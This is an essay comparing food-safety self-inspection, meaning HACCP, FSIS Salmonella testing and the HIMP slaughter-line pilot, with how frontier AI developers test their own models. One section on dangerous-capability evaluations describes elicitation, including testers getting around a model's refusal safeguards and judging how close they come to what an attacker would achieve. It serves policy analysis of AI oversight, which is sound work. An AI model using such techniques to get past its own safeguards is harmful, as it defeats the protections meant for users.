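# Should frontier AI testing follow the self-inspection model of food safety?

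## What self-inspection means in a food plant and in an AI company

Self-inspection means that a company routinely checks its own products for hazards and a regulator checks the company's checking. American meat and poultry plants work largely this way. Plant employees decide which hazards the plant must control, take the temperatures and keep the logs, and inspectors from the US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) check that they do. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also run most of the safety tests on their own products. Governments are now deciding who should check those tests, and the food system is one approach they could copy.

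In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord that relies on internal controls and outside audits. Duball (2026) reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcing the accord. President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies promised on 3 December to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no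 deadline for finishing their work.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than food supply chains do, and that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". They write that a developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an outside tester's work, even when it lets the tester see non-public information. Several of them work for organisations that test AI models, so they have some stake in the additional auditing they propose. Their comparison with food is still worth examining, because American regulators have tried two quite different ways of checking food.

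### A government inspector at every carcass

In the older system, government inspectors check the meat themselves. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* caused an outcry over filthy packing houses, and Congress responded in 1906 with the Federal Meat Inspection Act. Under that law and a later one for poultry, a federal inspector must examine every carcass at slaughter. *Meat Safety* (Harman, 1994), testimony to a Senate subcommittee on behalf of Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes how inspectors judge disease and contamination by sight, touch and smell. In fiscal year 1992 they inspected 89.2 million pigs, 30.8 million cattle and 6.8 billion birds.

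According to GAO's *Food Safety* (2001), inspectors on chicken lines stood at fixed stations just past the point where the plant opened the carcass and removed the organs. Most lines ran at 91 birds a minute with three inspectors, so each inspector had about two seconds to check a bird's outside, cavity and organs. The inspector then decided whether to condemn the bird, send it for trimming or let it continue down the line.

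An inspector can spot a tumour or a smear of faeces in two seconds, but detecting *Salmonella*, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, requires a laboratory. Congress designed the inspection system when diseased animals were the main worry. By the 1990s, veterinary science had brought many of those diseases under control, and bacteria had become the greatest risk. Harman told the senators that inspection was only marginally better at protecting people from harmful bacteria than it had been 87 years earlier. Visual inspection still had some value, because visible dirt and bacteria tend to occur together. But one plant that ran its own laboratory tests found high levels of bacteria on cleaned surfaces that had passed FSIS inspection, and an international conference of meat regulators concluded in 1993 that inspectors were spreading contamination from carcass to carcass with their hands.

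GAO calculated that in 1993 FSIS used about two-thirds of its 10,750 staff years to examine carcasses and make the required visits to processing plants, though these inspections could not detect microbes.

### Food for astronauts, and seven principles

The other way of checking food began in the space programme. In the early 1960s NASA needed meals that would not make anyone ill on the way to the Moon, and it developed them with the US Army's Natick Laboratories and the food company Pillsbury. NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone* credits Paul Lachance, who led the work at NASA, and Howard Bauman, Pillsbury's microbiologist. At first Lachance's team tested the finished food thoroughly and destroyed batch after batch when something looked wrong. But according to UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural institute, the team would have had to test almost all of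 the food to be statistically sure it was safe, leaving very little to eat.

From 1963 the Apollo programme office told all its contractors to look for possible points of failure in advance, a practice borrowed partly from military engineering. The guidelines were mainly about spacecraft hardware, but NASA also considered food critical to the mission, so Lachance and Bauman applied the guidelines to meals. They settled on three rules: look for the points in production where a hazard could enter, work out how to control it at each point, and take measurements there often. NASA also required careful records.

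Pillsbury publicly presented the Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point system, or HACCP, in 1971. Two deaths from botulism in canned soup that summer pushed canners to ask for regulation, which came in 1973. FSIS adopted HACCP for meat in 1996, after an outbreak of *E. coli* poisoning in 1993. The agency kept its existing inspection by sight, smell and touch and added HACCP to it (Congressional Research Service, 2010).

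By then the three rules had grown to seven principles. The standard American statement of them is *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997) by NACMCF, a committee that advises the US government on microbes in food. The committee's example is frozen cooked beef patties, and *Salmonella* in those patties can illustrate all seven principles.

1. Conduct a hazard analysis. A team at the plant goes through the ingredients and each production step, lists what could make a customer ill, and weighs how severe and how likely each danger is. Raw beef can carry *Salmonella*, and undercooked ground beef has caused outbreaks, so *Salmonella* goes into the plan.
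2. Determine the critical control points, meaning the steps where the plant can prevent the hazard, eliminate it or cut it to an acceptable level. Here the step is cooking. The bacteria came in earlier, with the raw meat, but the control does not have to sit where the hazard enters.
3. Establish critical limits, the measurable values that the plant must meet at that step. The team in the example settles on heat equivalent to 155°F (68°C) for 16 seconds. One plant might measure the inside of the patties as they leave the oven. Another might reach the same result by fixing the oven's temperature and humidity, the speed of the belt, and the thickness and composition of the patty.
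4. Monitor the limits, continuously if possible. Thermometers suit this job better than tests for bacteria, which take too long and easily miss low levels of contamination. Dairies rely on the same logic when they measure the time and temperature of pasteurisation and do not search the heated milk for survivors.
5. Decide on corrective actions in advance. If the oven runs too cool, employees hold the affected patties, find and fix the cause, decide what to do with the food, and write down what they did.
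6. Verify that the system works. Employees calibrate the thermometer, watch a colleague take the measurements and review the logs. The committee also recommends a periodic review of the whole system by someone independent, from inside or outside the company.
7. Keep records: the hazard analysis and the reasons behind it, the plan, the scientific support for the limits, and the daily logs.

A food plant does nearly all of the checking of its own safety system. FSIS's *HACCP Seven Principles* (2016), a training text for inspectors, divides this checking into four processes and assigns three to the plant. The plant must show that its limits are adequate, make sure from day to day that the system functions, and reassess the plan periodically. FSIS does the fourth, which is to check that the plant's system is doing its job. The plant also decides how often to take measurements and which employee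 takes them. Two plants with the same product may legitimately list different hazards, but a plant that leaves out a hazard because it seems unlikely must be able to justify the decision.

The change did give inspectors more information. Jenny Scott, an adviser at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees most other foods, told NASA that inspectors used to see only what was happening on the day of their visit. Plants did not have to keep safety records then, but now inspectors can read months of them.

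### Verification and validation

The sixth principle covers two tasks, verification and validation, and much of the argument about AI testing depends on distinguishing them. Verification is checking that the company carried out its plan or test as written. Validation is showing that the plan or test, if carried out, would control or reveal the hazard. NACMCF treats validation as part of verification, which makes it easy for a company to check that it followed the plan or test and assume that it works.

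To verify the limit of 155°F for 16 seconds, a supervisor checks the thermometer, watches an employee take a reading and goes back through the logs. These checks can show that the plant followed its plan, but not that the limit is hot enough for long enough. To validate the limit, the plant needs scientific evidence on how much heat destroys *Salmonella* in beef, and then must run studies in its own oven to confirm that every patty gets that much heat.

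Suppose the plant sets its limits for oven temperature and belt speed for a thin patty, then switches to a thicker one without revising the plan. The oven and belt stay within those limits and the logs are accurate, but the middle of the thicker patty comes out too cool and some *Salmonella* survives. An inspector who compares the logs with the plan will find nothing wrong. A plant can also have good limits but an employee who writes down temperatures without looking at the thermometer. An inspector can catch that by standing next to the oven, but to catch the bad limits, someone has to redo the science, test the patties, or wait for customers to get sick.

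This is why NACMCF recommends validating the plan again after a significant change in the product or process, after an unexplained failure, or when someone recognises a new hazard. The worst gap is a hazard that the plan never included. FSIS calls a careless hazard analysis a design flaw and warns that the plant may then make and ship dangerous food. This could happen even if employees followed the plan exactly every day.

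### Rules about plans, rules about results, and permission to sell

HACCP is the best-known case of management-based regulation, which requires a company to make and follow its own risk plan without prescribing each measure. *Leashes, not guardrails*, by Coglianese and Crum, recommends this approach for AI and lists the company's usual duties as identifying and monitoring its risks, putting protective procedures in place and documenting what it changes. Regulators or outside auditors may then examine the plan.

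The government could instead regulate the patty plant with a prescriptive rule, which would name the same oven and settings for every plant, or a performance rule, which would set a result, such as a maximum amount of *Salmonella* in the finished patty, and let the plant decide how to achieve it. As Cary Coglianese explains in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a regulator must know how every company ought to do its work before it can prescribe, and must be able to define the result clearly and measure it before it can set a performance standard. Regulators tend to use management-based rules when they can do neither, usually because the companies and their products vary too much. Food varies a great deal. General Mills makes Honey Nut Cheerios at three plants in North America, and each has its own HACCP plan. In practice governments mix the types, and a regulator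 can require a plan and also set a few fixed numerical limits.

The known weakness of the approach is that planning can become a paperwork exercise. The Regulatory Review essay acknowledges that companies may take the duty seriously at first and later neglect it, and that the evidence on long-term results is less clear than the evidence that such rules can reduce risk. For food, Coglianese and Crum cite a 2017 study by Minor and Parrett that found decreases in foodborne illness after plants adopted HACCP. Scott at the FDA was more cautious about quantifying the benefit, because health authorities were getting better at detecting outbreaks while industry was getting better at preventing them.

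Approval before sale is stricter than any of these, because the company may not sell the product until a regulator agrees, as with a new medicine. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes regulating frontier AI this way, with developers using evaluations to show that a model is ready. Old-fashioned carcass inspection applies the same idea to each bird. Under a HACCP plan, by contrast, the plant runs on its own judgement and the inspector looks for failures while production continues.

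### What a dangerous-capability evaluation is

AI developers already write somewhat similar plans and run somewhat similar tests. The central test is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which measures whether a model could help someone cause severe harm or could act dangerously on its own. Each evaluation has a threat, a threshold, a set of tasks, a score and a decision. For example, the threat might be a person with only basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon.

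The evaluators begin by working out the path to harm: who might cause it, what they cannot do unaided, and which missing pieces a model might supply. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that evaluators cannot turn test results into a risk assessment without this work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that biological weapons were one of the three most common threats, along with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

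Next, the developer sets a threshold, the level of ability at which it commits to act. In the OpenAI policy that METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 could.

Evaluators then choose the tasks. Nobody can responsibly ask volunteers to build a weapon, so evaluators use stand-ins. They may ask the model questions about laboratory work, have specialists probe it for days, or run a trial in which some people attempt a harmless but relevant task with the model's help and others with only an internet search. For cyberattacks, a common task is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to find a hidden item on a target computer. Any stand-in may be a poor proxy for the real task, and the AI Security Institute says evaluators need evidence and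 expert advice to show that it is a good one.

A model's first answer may not be its best, so testers try to bring out the most it can do, which is called elicitation. They reword the prompts, give the model software tools, train it further on similar problems, or get around the safeguards that make it refuse. Weak elicitation produces a reassuring score that means little. Seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison included a commitment to full elicitation. The AI Security Institute admitted in 2024 that it still had a long way to go before it could claim to come close to what a determined attacker would get out of a model.

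People or other AI models then score the answers, often using a marking guide written by experts, and compare the result with a baseline such as the performance of human experts or an earlier model. Someone at the company then decides what to do. The developer can release the model if it is well below the threshold. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer's policy usually calls for safeguards, such as a filter that blocks requests about weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model. Nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a release, and eight do so for halting development.

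Set beside a HACCP plan, the parts line up roughly as follows.

| Part of a HACCP plan | Cooked beef patties | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Is *Salmonella* a likely danger in this product? | Threat model and dangerous-capability evaluation: could this model help a novice make a weapon? |
| Critical control point | Cooking | Safeguards, such as a filter on requests |
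| Critical limit | 155°F for 16 seconds | A required level of performance for the safeguard |
| Monitoring | Thermometer readings | Checks on the safeguard in use, and repeat tests as the model changes |
| Corrective action | Hold the patties and fix the oven | Delay or halt the release, or strengthen the safeguards |
| Verification | Calibrate the thermometer and review the logs | Confirm that the developer ran the tests its policy describes |
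| Validation | Show that the heat kills *Salmonella* and reaches every patty | Show that the tasks would reveal the ability if the model had it, and that the safeguard would stop a real attacker |
| Records | Plan, scientific support and daily logs | Policy, test results and the reasons for the decision |

A capability threshold serves a different purpose from a critical limit, though both are cutoffs for a measurement. A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold learns that it needs a control, whereas a plant that meets its critical limit knows that its existing control is operating. The evaluation therefore corresponds to the hazard analysis at the start of a food safety plan. If an evaluation misses a real ability, the developer sees no reason to add a safeguard, just as a plant sees none when its hazard analysis leaves out *Salmonella*.

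Critical limits in food safety are also more precise than most AI companies' capability thresholds. FSIS requires a critical limit to be a measurable value, such as 155°F. Most AI companies describe their thresholds in words, such as "meaningful help" to a novice, which leave much more room for judgement. Only two of the twelve companies, xAI and Magic, relied heavily on numerical benchmarks. In its policy, as quoted by METR, Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds are more flexible while understanding of the risks is still developing.

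### Five questions to put to any inspection system

Five questions cover most of what matters about an inspection system, for food or for AI. The old carcass inspection is an easy first case.

1. Who chooses the tests? For carcasses, Congress and the inspection agency chose them, and the plant had no say.
2. Who runs them? A federal inspector did, on every animal.
3. What can the checker measure for itself? The inspector could measure whatever eyes, hands and nose could detect, which left out bacteria.
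4. What can the checker stop? The inspector could condemn a carcass on the spot.
5. How would a missed hazard come to light? Usually somebody had to fall ill, see a doctor and get the right diagnosis. Many never did: Harman gave the Centers for Disease Control's estimate of 6.5 million cases of foodborne illness a year, and the FDA's view that the true figure might be 80 million or more.

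## The 1996 food safety rule and the government's own Salmonella tests

Under a HACCP plan, a plant judges most of its own work. FSIS did not want to rely on that judgement alone, so when it made HACCP compulsory for meat and poultry in 1996, it also capped the share of a plant's raw product that could carry *Salmonella* and decided to run the *Salmonella* tests itself. In this approach, called verification sampling, the regulator tests a sample of the product to check the company's results.

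### Who tested for what

FSIS's final rule, *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996), required every plant to write down and follow daily cleaning procedures, analyse its hazards and run a HACCP plan. Plants with 500 or more employees had until January 1998 to get HACCP working, and the smallest had until January 2000.

Slaughter plants also had to test carcasses for ordinary *E. coli*, gut bacteria that are mostly harmless but show that faeces have reached the meat. A hog plant tested one carcass in every 1,000 and a chicken plant one in every 22,000. At the hog plant, an employee rubbed a sponge over the ham, belly and jowl, and a laboratory counted the bacteria. The plant met the FSIS criteria if, among its last 13 results, no more than three exceeded 10 bacteria per square centimetre and the latest did not exceed 10,000. FSIS treated these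 criteria as guidelines. If a plant did not meet them, the agency inspected it more closely but did not take the results as proof that the plant had lost control.

The *Salmonella* limits were binding. FSIS inspectors took unannounced samples and sent them to an agency laboratory. FSIS chose *Salmonella* because it caused more food poisoning than any other bacterium, it was common enough on raw meat for changes to show, and existing laboratory methods could detect it.

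FSIS first proposed that plants do this testing too, at one sample a day. Small plants objected to the cost, and many commenters thought *Salmonella* was a poor measure of how cleanly a slaughter line was running. FSIS therefore decided that plants would test for *E. coli* to keep their own process under control, and the agency would test for *Salmonella* to enforce a required result. It could not rely on the plants' *E. coli* counts for enforcement, because a carcass can have plenty of *E. coli* and no *Salmonella*, or the reverse. FSIS also wrote that its legal duty to inspect did not let it "simply assume" that a plant's system was producing safe food.

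FSIS based the limit for each product on the share of samples that tested positive in a nationwide survey. The shares ranged from 1 per cent for steers and heifers to 49.9 per cent for ground turkey, with hogs at 8.7 per cent and broiler chickens at 20 per cent. A ground turkey plant could pass with *Salmonella* in 29 of 53 samples. FSIS acknowledged that it had no scientific basis for calling any level safe. It chose the national average because many plants were already doing at least that well, so the others could too, and it expected to lower the limits as the industry improved.

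A plant that failed a round of tests had to take immediate action. After a second failure, it had to reassess its HACCP plan. After a third, FSIS would suspend inspection, effectively closing the plant, because nobody may sell meat without the federal mark of inspection. But meat could still be sold after a sample from it tested positive. The limit applied to the plant's overall performance, and FSIS kept marking raw meat "inspected and passed" even when it knew or suspected that some of it carried *Salmonella*. No technology, except possibly irradiation, could guarantee that raw meat was free of harmful bacteria.

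### How acceptance sampling works

FSIS used a method called acceptance sampling. The inspector takes a fixed number of items, counts the faulty ones, and passes the producer if the count is no higher than a preset limit. For hogs, FSIS took 55 samples and allowed at most 6 positives.

Luck affects the result. Suppose that exactly 8.7 per cent of a plant's carcasses carry *Salmonella*. On average, 55 samples will include 4.8 positives, but one round might turn up two and the next eight. If the inspector picks carcasses at random and each has the same chance *p* of being positive, the chance of getting exactly *k* positives in *n* samples is

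C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of *n*. Adding up this chance for every *k* from 0 to 6 gives the plant's chance of passing. At the limit of 8.7 per cent, it is 80 per cent. The table repeats the sum for cleaner and dirtier plants, and adds the chance that a plant fails three rounds in a row if nothing about it changes.

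| Share of hog carcasses with *Salmonella* | Chance of passing one round | Chance of failing three rounds running |
|---|---|---|
| 4.35% (half the limit) | 99.0% | Almost nil |
| 8.7% (the limit) | 80.1% | 0.8% |
| 13.05% (one and a half times the limit) | 41.2% | 20% |
| 17.4% (twice the limit) | 13.5% | 65% |

A plant at the limit had a one-in-five chance of failing each round through bad luck. Some commenters asked FSIS to raise that plant's chance of passing to 90 per cent, but the agency refused. The one-in-five chance of failing gave plants a reason to get cleaner than the limit, and a more generous test would also have let more dirty plants through. The three-failure rule protected unlucky plants, since one at the limit had less than a 1 per cent chance of failing three times in a row. But the rule also gave a plant with twice the permitted contamination about a one-in-three chance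 of getting through its first three rounds without a suspension, even if it did nothing to improve.

Sometimes a single fault is what matters, as when one contaminated can would be enough to kill. The chance that one random item is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* items are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

An inspector who takes 55 samples has a 99.3 per cent chance of finding a fault that affects 8.7 per cent of items. The chance drops to 42 per cent for a fault in 1 per cent of items and to 5 per cent for a fault in one item per thousand. The inspector would need about 3,000 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the rarest of these faults. The Apollo food team faced this problem when it tried to prove finished meals safe, and the same arithmetic applies to trial runs of an AI model.

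Neither formula includes the number of hogs the plant slaughters. Fifty-five random samples are about as informative for a huge plant as for a medium-sized one, so the method is cheap. FSIS expected to spend about $2 million a year on *Salmonella* testing nationwide. But the samples must represent normal production. FSIS generally took one or more a day, so a round of hog testing could last for weeks, which gave a plant time to notice it.

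### Supreme Beef and the loss of the power to close a plant

Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company that ground beef, was soon on its third round of tests, according to the Fifth Circuit's opinion in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2001). The limit for ground beef was *Salmonella* in 7.5 per cent of samples. FSIS found it in 47 per cent of the company's samples in the first round, which began in November 1998, and in 20.8 per cent in the second. Supreme appealed the second result because its own tests on parallel samples showed 7.5 per cent, just low enough to pass. If each side tested the 53 samples the rule called for, FSIS found 11 positives and the company found 4. FSIS rejected the appeal.

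Five weeks into the third round, FSIS told Supreme that it would fail again. In October 1999 the agency gave notice that it intended to suspend inspection. On the day the inspectors were due to leave, Supreme sued, and a district judge ordered them to stay.

Supreme argued that the bacteria came from the beef trimmings it bought. The appeals court accepted this in December 2001 and held the standard unlawful. The Federal Meat Inspection Act lets the government act against meat that insanitary conditions in a plant may have "rendered" injurious to health. The judges reasoned that a plant cannot render meat harmful if the meat was already harmful when it arrived. FSIS had tested only the finished beef, not the incoming trimmings, so it could not tell whether the contamination came from the plant or its supplies. The judges added that *Salmonella* does not make raw meat "adulterated", and so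 illegal to sell, because normal cooking kills it.

The judges were right about what the test could show, but Salmonella in an undercooked burger can make someone sick whether it came from the grinder or from its supplier. FSIS had also anticipated the problem. Grinders can't wash carcasses they never handle, so the agency had expected them to write cleanliness requirements into their contracts with suppliers.

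Supreme had gone bankrupt by the time it won. CIDRAP News reported in *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001) that the Department of Agriculture, which includes FSIS, lost the authority to shut a packing plant for exceeding the Salmonella limit. FSIS still chose and ran the test and measured the bacteria itself.

FSIS could still publish its test results. It had promised in the 1996 rule to make its *Salmonella* data public, and in 2008 it began posting the results of individual chicken plants that had done less well, which made those results visible to supermarkets and restaurant chains.

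### Chicken parts, hogs and the withdrawn proposal

FSIS tightened its *Salmonella* limit for whole chickens in 2011. Two years later, only 3.9 per cent of whole-chicken samples tested positive, according to a report from the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), *Incidence and Trends of Infection with Pathogens Transmitted Commonly Through Food*. But most people buy chicken in pieces, and when FSIS surveyed raw chicken parts in 2012, it estimated that 24 per cent carried *Salmonella*. The two figures come from different sampling programmes, so the comparison is rough.

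A large outbreak linked to the producer Foster Farms then drew attention to raw chicken. FSIS responded with standards for chicken parts, which took effect in 2016, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Taking Salmonella Seriously* (2018).

FSIS stopped its own *Salmonella* sampling of hog carcasses after a national survey in 2010–2011, so the 6-in-55 test no longer applies to them. The plants do the routine testing. According to a proposed rule from FSIS (2026), every hog slaughter plant must sample for microbes to monitor its own process, and plants with permission to run faster lines must share their results with the agency.

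FSIS spent years preparing a stricter rule for poultry. It would have banned the sale of certain raw chicken and turkey products if they had more than a set amount of *Salmonella* and carried one of the strains most likely to make people ill. The rule would have let the agency act against the product itself, which the 1996 standards never let it do. Food Safety Magazine's *30th Anniversary Retrospective* records that FSIS published the proposal in August 2024 and announced in late April 2025 that it was withdrawing it.

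### Did fewer people get ill?

The best-known estimate of the rule's benefit comes from Michael Williams and Eric Ebel, who worked at FSIS. They combined data from the CDC and other health agencies in a model of illness from chicken, and estimated that the country had at least 190,000 fewer *Salmonella* illnesses from broilers in 2000 than in 1995, according to Food Safety News' *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken* (2012). The share of contaminated broiler carcasses fell by 56 per cent over the same years, according to the NCC Washington Report (2012), a chicken industry newsletter. FSIS still credited that fall to changes under the rule in 2021, the National Law Review noted.

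This was a before-and-after comparison with no group of plants outside the rule, so it cannot separate the effect of HACCP from other changes in the chicken business over those five years. The researchers later became more careful about causes. In *Changes in Salmonella contamination in meat and poultry*, Williams, Ebel and colleagues (2020) found that contamination had fallen overall since the rule, but unevenly across products and over time, and wrote that the data could not identify the cause.

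The same difficulty arises with chicken parts. FSIS chose the 2016 limits on the assumption that they would cut contamination by 30 per cent, according to *Assessing the effectiveness of performance standards for Salmonella contamination of chicken parts* (Williams, Ebel and colleagues, 2021). Contamination fell by 75 per cent, more than twice the predicted amount, which suggests that the standard was not the only cause. Food Safety Magazine reported that FSIS thought other factors might account for part of the fall, including stricter demands from retailers and better animal husbandry.

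FSIS's *Exploratory Salmonella Sampling Report* (2024) reports that *Salmonella* on poultry has fallen by 50 per cent since the standards began, but that the rate of illness attributed to poultry has stayed steady. The CDC estimates that *Salmonella* in food makes more than a million Americans ill each year, and more than a fifth of those cases come from poultry.

Critics had already pointed out that *Salmonella* illness was not falling along with contamination. FSIS replied in 2011 that progress in one food could be hidden by worsening in another, according to WATTAgNet's *Will tougher Salmonella standards for poultry reduce human illness*. That is a fair answer about illness from all sources, but it does not explain a flat rate of illness from poultry alone.

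Part of the explanation may be that the test shows only whether a sample contains Salmonella, not how many bacteria it contains or how dangerous the strain is. NACMCF (2023) reported that poultry-related infections with two strains, Typhimurium and Heidelberg, had declined. If the total held steady over the same period, infections with other strains must have increased.

Outbreak records are also mixed. *Trends in foodborne outbreaks and outbreak-associated illnesses using a Bayesian trend model* (Bazaco, Batz and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the FDA, FSIS and CDC, compared 2014–2018 with 1998–2003. *Salmonella* outbreaks from meat and poultry made about 318 more people ill per year in the later period, with a plausible range of 69 to 665. *Listeria* outbreaks from meat and poultry became rarer. Outbreaks from meat of *E. coli* O157, the strain behind the 1993 poisonings,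 also became rarer and made about 51 fewer people ill per year.

These figures begin in 1998, when large plants had just adopted HACCP, so they cannot measure the change from the old system. They also exclude illnesses outside recognised outbreaks. But the contrast between *E. coli* O157 and *Salmonella* is suggestive, because HACCP plans cover both and the law treats them differently. FSIS has declared *E. coli* O157 an adulterant in raw ground beef, so a plant may not sell a batch that tests positive. Bazaco and colleagues count that decision among the measures that substantially reduced illness.

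### The juice study

The best-designed study is about fruit juice. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, used CDC data from 1998 to 2008 and a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in illness from products under the rule and subtracts the change from products outside it, so that trends common to both cancel out. They concluded that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compared favourably with its costs.

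The estimate is surprisingly large. Vojdani et al. (2008) counted 21 juice outbreaks reported to the CDC from 1995 to 2005, with 1,366 illnesses, or about 124 a year. The rule can hardly have prevented four times as many reported illnesses as juice was causing. Minor and Parrett may have counted more kinds of products, since they refer to "juice-bearing products", or a few big outbreaks may have distorted the comparison. It is easier to believe that the rule reduced illnesses than that it prevented as many as estimated.

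Besides a plan, the juice rule required makers to prove that their treatment cut the dangerous bacteria by a factor of 100,000. A plant with pasteurising equipment can do that, but a raw chicken plant has no equivalent step. The study is therefore good evidence for combining a plan with a strict numerical standard, but weaker evidence for a plan alone.

In 2019, Canada tried a narrower requirement for frozen, raw, breaded chicken, which people easily mistake for cooked food. According to Food Safety Magazine, researchers concluded that the requirement substantially reduced *Salmonella* in those products and contributed significantly to a fall in human cases.

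### The case that HACCP was mostly paperwork

*Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, testimony to a Senate committee from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues against compulsory HACCP. It accepts that HACCP worked well while companies used it voluntarily, where it suited them, but argues that making it law turned it into a mandate to produce documents. The FDA imposed it on all seafood although the main danger was raw oysters, which go through no step that kills bacteria, and illnesses from oysters roughly doubled by 2011. The FDA also imposed it on all juice although only apple and orange juice were causing trouble, and those needed pasteurisation. For meat and poultry, the testimony gives a 20-year cost of $2.2 billion and cites a later study which concluded that the costs could "plausibly exceed" the benefits.

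The 1996 rule required a lot of paperwork. FSIS expected an employee to spend five minutes recording and filing each check at a control point, and a reviewer to spend two more. It estimated the rule's total burden at about 8 million hours. Over 20 years, record-keeping for HACCP would cost the industry $440 million, more than any other item.

The $2.2 billion was the estimate for the 1995 proposal, which required far more testing by plants. FSIS estimated that the final rule would cost $968 million to $1.16 billion. It calculated that the rule would pay for itself if it removed 15 to 17 per cent of four kinds of bacteria from meat and poultry under its lowest estimate of the possible benefits, or 4 to 5 per cent under its highest. *Salmonella* on chicken has fallen by much more than that. But FSIS had assumed that illness would fall in proportion to contamination, and illness from *Salmonella*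 in poultry has not. The critics' doubts about value for money are therefore harder to dismiss for *Salmonella* in poultry than for *Listeria* or *E. coli* O157.

The point about oysters also applies to raw chicken. HACCP works best where the plant has a step, such as cooking, that destroys the hazard. A chicken slaughterhouse can wash, chill and disinfect its birds, but it ships them raw and relies on customers to kill any remaining bacteria by cooking the meat.

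Mercatus would rather have the government trace outbreaks to their source, publish what went wrong and let buyers punish careless suppliers. FSIS had answered a similar argument in 1996, saying that shoppers cannot see bacteria and people who get ill can seldom tell which food was responsible, so a company that sells contaminated meat rarely faces consequences. CDC data support the agency on this point, with an estimated 29 unreported cases of *Salmonella* for every confirmed one.

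## The pilot plants where company staff took over sorting, 1997 to 2014

Under the 1996 rule, government inspectors still sorted sound carcasses from bad ones on the slaughter line. In June 1997 FSIS announced an experiment, the HACCP-Based Inspection Models Project (HIMP), in which company employees would do that sorting and inspectors would spend more time checking the company's work. The agency argued that sorting was properly the plant's job, and that doing it made inspectors spend time on defects that seldom made anyone ill.

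Every plant in the pilot joined voluntarily. According to a 2013 GAO report, FSIS agreed with the inspectors' union in May 1999 to limit the pilot to 20 chicken plants, 5 turkey plants and 5 hog plants.

### Who did what on the line

An earlier GAO report, from December 2001, describes what replaced the three inspectors on a typical chicken line:

1. Company employees called sorters took over the inspectors' positions. They examined each bird and removed any that looked diseased or contaminated.
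2. One FSIS inspector stood near the end of the line, just before the chiller, and looked at every bird the sorters had let through.
3. A second FSIS inspector moved up and down the line, checked that the plant was following its HACCP plan, and picked 80 birds per shift at random for a closer look. The old system called for 20.

The line handled about 43,000 birds per shift, so the closer inspection covered roughly one bird in 540. The inspector stationed before the chiller saw only the birds' backs and generally did not touch them. The organs had been removed by that point, so an inspector also examined the organs of the first 300 birds in each flock to catch a viral disease that affects whole flocks.

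In hog plants, employees sorted the live animals as well as the carcasses. Inspectors worked at up to three fixed positions and still examined each head, set of organs and carcass after the employees had finished, according to FSIS's *Evaluation of HACCP Inspection Models Project (HIMP) for Market Hogs* (2014).

At the first 14 plants to switch, 11 for chicken and 3 for hogs, the number of inspectors on the slaughter floor fell 22 per cent, from 259 to 202. The average line went from three inspectors to two. Other changes explain part of the drop at three of the plants.

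FSIS did not require the sorters to have any training. Plant managers told GAO that they gave sorters between 4 and 80 hours of classroom training. Australia, which had made a similar change, required about 600 hours of training, an examination and a licence. In 2013 GAO consulted 11 groups from industry, labour, consumer advocacy and animal welfare, and all of them named the lack of required or standardised training as a weakness. FSIS replied that its inspectors watched the line and could make the plant correct its mistakes.

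FSIS chose the pass marks. Veterinarians from its contractor, the Research Triangle Institute (RTI), examined about 2,000 birds that government inspectors had passed at each of 16 chicken plants. For each of five quality defects, FSIS ranked the plants and set the limit at the twelfth-best result. Some of these limits were generous, and one allowed feathers or similar defects on 80 birds in 100. For the two safety defects, visible faeces and signs of infection such as blood poisoning, FSIS set the limit at zero. Traditional inspection had not achieved that, since at the twelfth-best plant 1.5 per cent of the birds that government inspectors had passed had faeces on them.

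### The union's lawsuit

FSIS originally meant to remove all its inspectors from fixed positions. One inspector would oversee the line and another would verify the plant's work. In April 1998 the inspectors' union, the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), sued, arguing that the meat and poultry laws require a government official to inspect each carcass after slaughter.

A district judge ruled for the government in 1999, reasoning that "inspection" need not mean that an official looks at, touches and smells the carcass. In June 2000 the federal appeals court in Washington reversed that ruling. The court held that both laws require federal inspectors to decide whether a product is adulterated, and that FSIS could not hand that decision to company employees.

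FSIS responded by putting at least one inspector back on each line. The district judge accepted the new design in January 2001 because a federal inspector now made the critical decision about each carcass. The union appealed again and lost in 2002. According to GAO's summary, the modified pilot did not violate the law. Company staff could therefore sort carcasses, as long as a government inspector still judged each one they passed.

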